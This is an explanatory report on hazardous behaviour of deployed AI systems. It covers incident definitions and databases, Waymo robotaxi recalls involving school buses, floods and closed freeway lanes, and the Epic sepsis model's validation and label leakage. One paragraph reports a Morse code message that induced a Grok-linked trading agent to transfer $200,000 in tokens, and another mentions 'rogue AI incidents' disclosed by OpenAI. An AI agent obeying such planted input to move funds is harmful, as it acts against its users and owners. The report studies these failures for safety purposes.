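# Hazardous behaviour of AI systems in use: cases, causes and ways to predict it before release

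## What counts as hazardous behaviour, intended use and a failure mode

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry passengers, estimate which hospital patients are falling ill, hold conversations and write software. An AI system behaves hazardously when it does something that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone is harmed on that occasion. Such behaviour often surprises the company that built the system. Developers test their systems, but they usually release them before anyone knows all the ways people will use them or all the ways they can fail. Researchers and regulators collect records of what went wrong after release, and they also try to predict, before release, what will go wrong. Both kinds of work rely on a few terms that people in the field do not all use in the same way.

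### The basic terms

The table gives each term the meaning it has in the following sections, with a library's stepladder as the everyday example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm follows | One of the ladder's steps has a crack in it |
| Incident | An event in which a system's behaviour or use led to harm or a near miss | The step snaps, and the reader standing on it falls or grabs the shelf in time |
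| Failure mode | A particular way in which a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that bring it about | The steps crack under loads above 150 kg |
| Intended use | The purpose, users and conditions that a developer names for the system | An adult fetches a book from a high shelf |
| Foreseeable misuse | Use outside the stated purpose that a developer could reasonably expect of people | Someone stands on the very top to change a light bulb |
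| Operating domain | The stated conditions (places, weather, users, inputs, permissions) within which a system should work | Level indoor floors and loads up to 150 kg |
| Developer | Whoever builds the model or system | The ladder factory |
| Deployer | Whoever puts the system to work in a product or an organisation | The library that buys the ladder for its reading room |

A failure mode includes the conditions under which the error occurs, because a tester can do little without them. "Chatbots make things up" describes only a type of error, whereas a developer can test for, warn about or repair a failure mode such as "this chatbot invents court rulings when a lawyer asks about a point that no court has decided". Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They apply it to "recurring patterns of sociotechnical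 breakdown" that contribute to harm, including patterns that begin in a system's design or in the decision to release it. In their usage, careless collection of training data is a failure mode even if every answer looks fine.

Hazard also differs from risk, which European Union law defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A person can identify a hazard, such as a cracked step, without knowing either quantity. With AI systems, people can often describe a hazard long before they can quantify the risk.

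The EU's AI Act defines both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and its duties to assess risk rely on both. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the promotional and sales materials. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A claim in an advertisement can therefore widen the intended purpose, just as a claim in the instructions can.

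"Reasonably foreseeable misuse", in the same article, means use that does not accord with the intended purpose but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse doesn't require any intent to harm, just as a person who stands on top of a ladder may only want to change a bulb. The clause about other systems matters more each year, as developers connect AI programs so that one program's output becomes another's instructions.

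These definitions suit a product with a single job better than a general-purpose model, which the Act describes as able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". If a company offers a chatbot for almost any request, very little ordinary use counts as misuse, and the stated purpose gives little guidance on what to test.

### Incidents and hazards in the OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to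 property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which proposed these definitions, counts psychological harm as harm to health. "Use" includes use outside the intended purpose, such as deliberate misuse. A near miss is classed as a hazard because no harm resulted.

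*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead counts near misses as incidents in its working definition, as safety scientists commonly do, and so does the table above. According to the same paper, no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. Incident counts therefore depend on the definition used. If a driverless taxi brakes to a halt just short of a cyclist, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under the paper's. It is not a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because that term requires death, serious damage to health or property, or harm of comparable weight.

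### Intended, actual and understood uses

The problem of unforeseen behaviour can be put exactly by comparing three sets of uses. Let I be the uses that a developer intends, A the actual uses that people make of the system, and K the understood uses, meaning those whose failure modes somebody has established in time to act on them. A use here is a task together with its conditions, so a taxi ride on a dry street and the same ride on an icy one count separately. The gap is then

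A ∖ K,

the actual uses that nobody has yet understood. It has two parts: intended uses that people make without anyone knowing how the system fails in them, and unintended uses of which the same is true.

The danger lies in actual uses outside K. A use that nobody makes harms nobody. When a use is both actual and understood, the developer can repair the fault, print a warning, restrict what the system may do, or hold back the release. Harm still happens in these cases, sometimes a great deal of it, but somebody had the chance to prevent it. Outside K nobody has had that chance, so no safeguard exists except by luck, and the people who monitor the system do not know what to look for.

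This argument does not depend on the developer's intention, because a statement of purpose is not evidence of how a system will behave. The ladder's maker, for example, knows that people stand on the top, has measured when the ladder tips over, and has put a sticker there. That use is unintended but understood. If the maker also sells the ladder for "all indoor floors" but has only tried it on wood, then someone who uses it on polished marble is using it as intended, but nobody has examined how it behaves there, so the result is more likely to be a surprise.

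Recent AI incidents have happened both within and outside intended use. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly hit a bus shelter in the city too. Such robots are meant to deliver things along pavements, and bus shelters are a normal part of a pavement. In May 2026 a user of the social network X reportedly sent a Morse code message that induced an automated trading program linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens, which no developer intended. Whether any of these events lay outside K depends on what the companies' engineers knew beforehand, which is usually the hardest fact for an outsider to establish.

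Understanding is what allows anyone to estimate risk. The expected harm from a system is

H = Σ n(u) · p(u) · s(u), summed over every use u in A,

where n(u) is how often people make the use, p(u) the probability of harm on each occasion, and s(u) the severity of that harm. For an understood use, a developer has at least a rough idea of p and s. For the others it has none. Most of them may well be harmless, with p close to zero, but nobody can say which ones are not, and n can be very large. If people make some use of a chatbot a million times a day and it goes wrong once in 100,000 times, it goes wrong ten times a day.

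The sets change over time, although the discussion so far treats them as fixed. People keep finding new uses after release, so A grows. An update to the model can shrink K at once, because what testers learned about the old version may not hold for the new one.

### What incident records can and cannot show

Past incidents seem the natural place to measure the gap. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. The database is modelled on accident records in transport and computer security. Contributors submit news reports, and editors merge the reports about one event into a single numbered entry. The criteria for inclusion are deliberately broad and cover near harms as well as harms.

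Recorded AI incidents have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Atherton, lead editor of the AI Incident Database, reported 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, February 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). By mid-November 2026 the numbering on the database's home page had reached 1828, which is 210 higher than at the end of the May to July batch.

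It is tempting to read these figures as a measure of how dangerous AI has become. A simple identity shows the difficulty:

R = N · q · c,

where R is the number of recorded incidents, N the number of times people use AI systems, q the probability of an incident on each use, and c the share of incidents that journalists report and editors then enter. The database supplies R. To get the rate q, someone would also need N and c, and nobody has good figures for either. The 55% rise would follow if people had used AI 55% more while the systems stayed exactly as safe as before. It would also follow if reporters had simply paid closer attention, and Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that media scrutiny does account for part of the increase.

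The editors' own searches also change c. Kosovo has fifteen of the 148 entries in the batch, including 14 of the 25 on political influence operations, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards through older coverage. The roundup explains this and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur. Entry dates can also mislead, because more than 50 of the 148 entries concern events from before 2026, a few of them from as far back as 2020. The count for a past year therefore keeps changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions. The database depends heavily on one person's effort. Its list of contributors credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous submitters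 together, in second place, with 156.

Much of the record concerns deliberate misuse rather than malfunction. Scams, impersonation and fraud make up the largest group in the batch, with 27 entries. Political influence operations account for 25 and sexual abuse through synthetic images for 12. In nearly all of these 64 entries, 43% of the 148, a person set out to deceive or hurt somebody and the software did what that person asked. Two of the political entries are real malfunctions, in which chatbots misjudged authentic wartime footage or photographs. Robots, vehicles and other physical machines account for 18 entries. Another 11 concern AI-assisted cyberattacks and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands), and several of these are also the work of criminals. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, and that since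 2023 incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

A voice-cloning program that helps a scammer fake a kidnapping call has worked as designed. The use is unintended but well understood, so it lies outside the gap. The record includes such cases, which is another reason it is a poor guide to the size of A ∖ K, apart from the cases it leaves out.

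The database probably leaves out most of what happens. Atherton told Booth that "all the reporting that has happened globally is a fraction" of the harm people experience, and not every news report reaches the database. News also favours failures that people can see. When Li and colleagues put scenarios to 960 people in the United States, the participants were widely aware of failures that show in a system's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that stem from choices about design and release. Reporters may well overlook the same failures.

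Companies also keep their own records of incidents, which become public late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical", though it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they occurred. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts a report by the news site Axios from a few weeks earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many of those episodes may have harmed nobody, so they can't be compared directly with the AIID's entries. Still, the AIID grows by only 148 entries in a quarter, so it covers only a small part of what developers have on file.

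A second public record also shows how much the count depends on the method. The OECD's monitor draws on a news service that, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then labels the events. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the monitor's count at 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AIID recorded in the whole of 2025. Part of the difference arises because the monitor also includes hazards, broadly interpreted. By September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 events. Among the latest were a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies, a television interview with the head of Anthropic and a battle between two naval drones. According to the same page,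 incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, even while they attract more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the data as a record of media coverage and traces which of 14 themes were gaining or losing a share of that coverage.

A single well-attested entry in these records proves that a failure mode exists, and any developer who reads it can test for the same fault. The two bus shelter crashes in Chicago don't show how often delivery robots crash, but they give other companies a good reason to test how their robots respond to glass panes.

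For that purpose, the detail of a case matters more than the number of cases. The five in the next sections were chosen because they are well documented and because the gap lay in a different place in each, so they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Driverless taxis met school buses and flooded roads on ordinary trips. Hospitals used a prediction model for the purpose its developer sold it for. Many users of a general chatbot came to treat it as a confidant. Programmers gave coding agents enough access to delete live data. In the last case, a safety test harmed a company that had no part in the testing.

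## Waymo robotaxis at school buses and flooded roads

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells taxi rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. It operated in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo intends its cars for ordinary trips on public roads, where they can encounter a school bus that has stopped to let children off or a main road flooded by a storm. The cars have behaved dangerously in both situations.

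### Operating domain, testing and safety case

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* gives the example of a car whose domain includes local roads and sunny days but not highways or blizzards. A car outside its domain need not continue the trip, but it must still keep people safe, for instance by pulling over.

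A company applying to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit must name the domain. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and the company needs new approval before it enlarges the area. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traces how Waymo's domain grew. In December 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of the neighbouring county. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of Northern and Southern California that November. A domain drawn on a map contains a huge number of situations that nobody has listed individually.

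Waymo supports its claim that the cars are safe within the domain with simulation, road testing and a written safety case. In simulation, the driving software steers a virtual car through recorded or invented traffic scenes, so engineers can repeat a rare situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Road testing starts on closed courses and moves to public streets in phases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated domain. One step in a robotaxi's safety case might be that the car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop sign out, supported by evidence from simulated and real encounters. If that claim is false, the conclusion has less support, even if the other evidence is good.

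### The school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out, and drivers must generally wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded away. The same law applied to a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat that approached a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. A media report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open inquiry PE25013 on 17 October. NHTSA noted in its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, NHTSA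 thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report of 10 December, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had been present for some time without causing the problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, and it rolled this version out widely in mid-September. When the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined from the new predictions that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

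Making room for buses is sensible, and better predictions should make driving safer. The failure arose only when the two were combined and a school bus was loading or unloading. The software may well have handled this situation properly in August, but an update had made it dangerous by September.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the number of buses the cars had passed. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to visit a workshop. It formally declared a safety defect that Waymo believed it had repaired three weeks earlier. The company knew of 12 traffic citations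 connected with the fault and of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, did not believe the repair had worked. On 20 November its lawyer wrote that Waymo cars had committed five violations since a letter from the company on 5 November. In the memo, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed and kept its cars on the road. Some of the five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, because the rollout lasted until 17 November, but that does not explain the violations in January.

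*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs one of these incidents from video. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them. At about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on an Austin street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Two days later the district reported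 another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News. The NTSB opened its investigation that month and later added an incident from 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The board has published only preliminary findings and has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

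There is therefore no official explanation yet for why the software fix did not end the problem, but the preliminary facts of 12 January suggest one. Waymo had removed one reason for the software to drive on, but the cars could still pass a bus for other reasons, including a wrong answer from a person. The software had evidently not determined whether the bus's signals were on, because it sent that question to remote assistance. Remote assistance is supposed to help when the software is uncertain, but here the car had already stopped, and it drove on because of the answer it received.

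Koopman doubts that Waymo's original explanation was complete. In many of the videos the cars do not visibly stop or even slow down for the bus, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved off too early. Koopman also speculates that a large change in how Waymo uses machine learning caused the problem, but offers no direct evidence. The mismatch with the videos is the more serious objection because it suggests that several faults produced the same visible result. An engineer who fixes one of them may then wrongly believe that the whole problem is solved.

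In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, the later changes may have worked better than the first one, but a lack of citations is weak evidence because a car receives one only if somebody records the violation and reports it.

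The known cases come mostly from places where somebody was recording. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and Koopman suspects that similar incidents go unrecorded in cities whose buses have none. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

### The flooded road

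On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in. No one was hurt, but a car can lose its grip on the road in deep water, and this one could have been carrying a passenger.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time. It wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, which may be why the software only slowed the car, but the report gives no cause. The school-bus fault came with a particular update, but the recall for this one covers software going back to March 2022, so it may have been present for up to four years before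 a car met the conditions that exposed it.

The interim remedy narrowed the cars' operating domain, meaning where and when they may drive, but did not change how they respond to water. Starting on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. It also suspended its service in San Antonio. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that the company later returned the cars to the road there, at first without passengers. The permanent repair was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

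A smaller domain protects people quickly because the company can impose it before working out how to repair the software. But the restriction depends on a forecast of where floods will occur, and if the forecast misses one, a car that encounters the water will respond as it did before.

This case is the clearest example of what went wrong in Waymo's incidents. The car was being used as intended and detected the hazard, but responded wrongly. It would have passed a test that only checked whether the software recognised flood water. To find the fault, a tester would have had to observe how the car responded to deep water on a fast road.

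### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed its next recall in July 2026, for 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix, Arizona, had driven past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failure to recognise a zone is a fault of perception, unlike the error in San Antonio. The wrong weighting resembles the school-bus fault, in which one reasonable aim overrode a more important one.

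Waymo took its cars off the freeways, updated the software and began to return them on 25 June. The updated cars were supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when in doubt. But there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident on 6 November, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to force it to slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

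On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. At the end of the month it issued two more recalls, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed lanes, and for now Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them by hand.

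After these incidents, the school-bus case looks less like a single unlucky update. Twice, Waymo found and explained a fault, released a software fix, and then saw more incidents of the same general kind. Engineers can test a fix against past incidents, but the next school bus or row of cones will differ from those in some way. The public documents show no similar pattern for the flood recall, perhaps because Waymo immediately limited the conditions in which its cars could drive and left the software fix for later.

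### A low crash rate and a specific failure

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. Potter reports that, according to Waymo, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a reduction of about 92%.

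These comparisons divide the number of crashes by the miles the cars drove without a person at the wheel, then set the result against an estimated rate for human drivers. Crash rates differ between cities and types of road, so the estimate needs to come from driving similar to the robotaxis'. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and would understate Waymo's advantage. The percentages are the company's own, but a reduction of 82% is large enough that moderate errors in the estimate would not erase it, and nothing in the recalls contradicts it.

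A fleet can have such a record and still behave badly in one particular situation, because the overall crash rate is a weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of miles that the cars drive in situation i and rᵢ is the crash rate per mile in that situation. Suppose that human drivers have an average rate of 1 and that the robotaxis have a rate of 0.18, which is the 82% reduction. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 leads past a loading school bus, and that the robotaxis' crash rate on those miles is 100, a hundred times the human average. These last two numbers are invented for the example. The overall rate becomes

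R = 0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19.

Even if Waymo's cars were extremely dangerous near school buses, the company could still report 81% fewer crashes instead of 82%, and nobody looking at the total would notice the difference.

The actual effect on Waymo's figures was even smaller. No car hit anybody in the school-bus incidents, so dozens of illegal passes added nothing to the crash rate, which measures only harm, not hazards. Because collisions are rare, a run of passes without one does not prove that the next pass will be safe.

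Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles on earlier versions of its software, so the total is questionable evidence about the current version. At two million miles a week, the fleet needs almost a year to drive another 100 million, but the faulty release of August 2025 was corrected after only eleven weeks. Waymo would replace a version long before it had driven enough miles to support a claim about rare crashes.

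School bus figures would be better evidence than the overall average, but the available ones are poor. Peña expressed confidence that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman disputes this with a rough calculation. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers in an area with some 700,000 residents, a rate Koopman puts at roughly 1%.

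That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so encounters more school buses. A sound comparison would divide violations by the number of times each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus, and neither Waymo's statement nor Koopman's estimate does this. Human drivers are also a low standard for comparison, since School Bus Fleet reports that they committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations in Austin that school year.

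Koopman's article gives a second figure that is harder for Waymo to answer. According to an assistant chief of the district's police, about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another. A human driver who gets a ticket usually changes their behaviour, and one driver's mistake doesn't affect how others drive. Waymo's cars all run closely related software, so a fault can appear across the fleet within weeks, and in this case it remained after the first repair. Once engineers find a repair that works, it can spread just as fast, which is an advantage over human drivers.

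Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Applied literally, this standard could keep a car off the road for handling one rare situation worse than people do, even if the car would save many lives overall. The standard is much more reasonable for a known fault that the company can avoid. Waymo's low crash rate is a good argument for running the service, but it does not show that, while the fault remained, the cars had to keep driving near school buses that were loading.

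Waymo restricted its operating domain for floods within a day and later did the same for freeways, but it refused the Austin school district's request to do so for school buses. The district's proposed hours would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day. Some passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who are more dangerous if Waymo's crash figures are right. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions that would have disrupted service less, such as routing the cars away from scheduled bus stops when buses are due. School districts publish those times, and since 2016 Austin's has had an app that tracks its buses.

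## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and that hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The hospitals used the model for its intended purpose, but at the University of Michigan it was poor at finding patients whom doctors had not already found. A hospital's prediction model can miss a sick patient without anyone noticing, so researchers have to compare thousands of scores with medical records to learn how often this happens.

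Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, so an automatic warning could save lives if it came before doctors had acted.

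### Scores, alerts and accuracy

Epic developed the first version with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, recorded between 2013 and 2015 according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input from the patient's record, such as an order for antibiotics, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In general form, the calculation is

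z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where the x's are the inputs, the b's are the weights, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, and the software calculates a new one every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

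This example uses seven invented patients to show how researchers measure the accuracy of such a model. The hospital has set its threshold at 6.

| Patient | Highest score | Alert? | Sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 7 | Yes | No |
| C | 5 | No | No |
| D | 4 | No | No |
| E | 3 | No | Yes |
| F | 2 | No | No |
| G | 1 | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alert, here one of two, or 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, also one of two here. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 3, the model would also catch patient E, raising sensitivity to 100%. But three of the five alerts would then be false, so positive predictive value would fall to 40%.

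The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alarm, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The table contains ten such pairs. Patient A outscores all five patients without sepsis and patient E outscores two of them, so the AUC is 7/10, or 0.70. A model that ranked patients at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have 1.

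### The 2021 validation

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. This kind of study tests a model on patients from a place that did not supply the data used to build it. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that they compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

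Dai and Pratte (2021), in *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis*, report that at a threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and people who receive that many false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

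Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first, and had picked a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose the same threshold for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC.

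Epic also argued that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and the researchers cited the same share as evidence that the model added little. Finding 183 more patients with sepsis is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Causes of the gap

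Much of the difference between the AUCs came from how sepsis was defined. According to University of Michigan IHPI, Epic identified cases in its training data from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under its own definition, but disagreed with Epic about whether that definition was useful to hospitals.

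The model's inputs made this worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at one o'clock. The order pushes the model's score above the threshold at 12:20, and the software sends an alert. A researcher who counts every score before one o'clock will credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

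*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the Epic model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

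| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is slightly worse than chance. The excellent-looking result in the first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis.

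Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from doctors. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so leakage may explain less than half of the drop in Epic's model. The strictest result, 0.47, also depends on treating blood tests as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. When the researchers left out only the scores after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC of Epic's model was 0.55.

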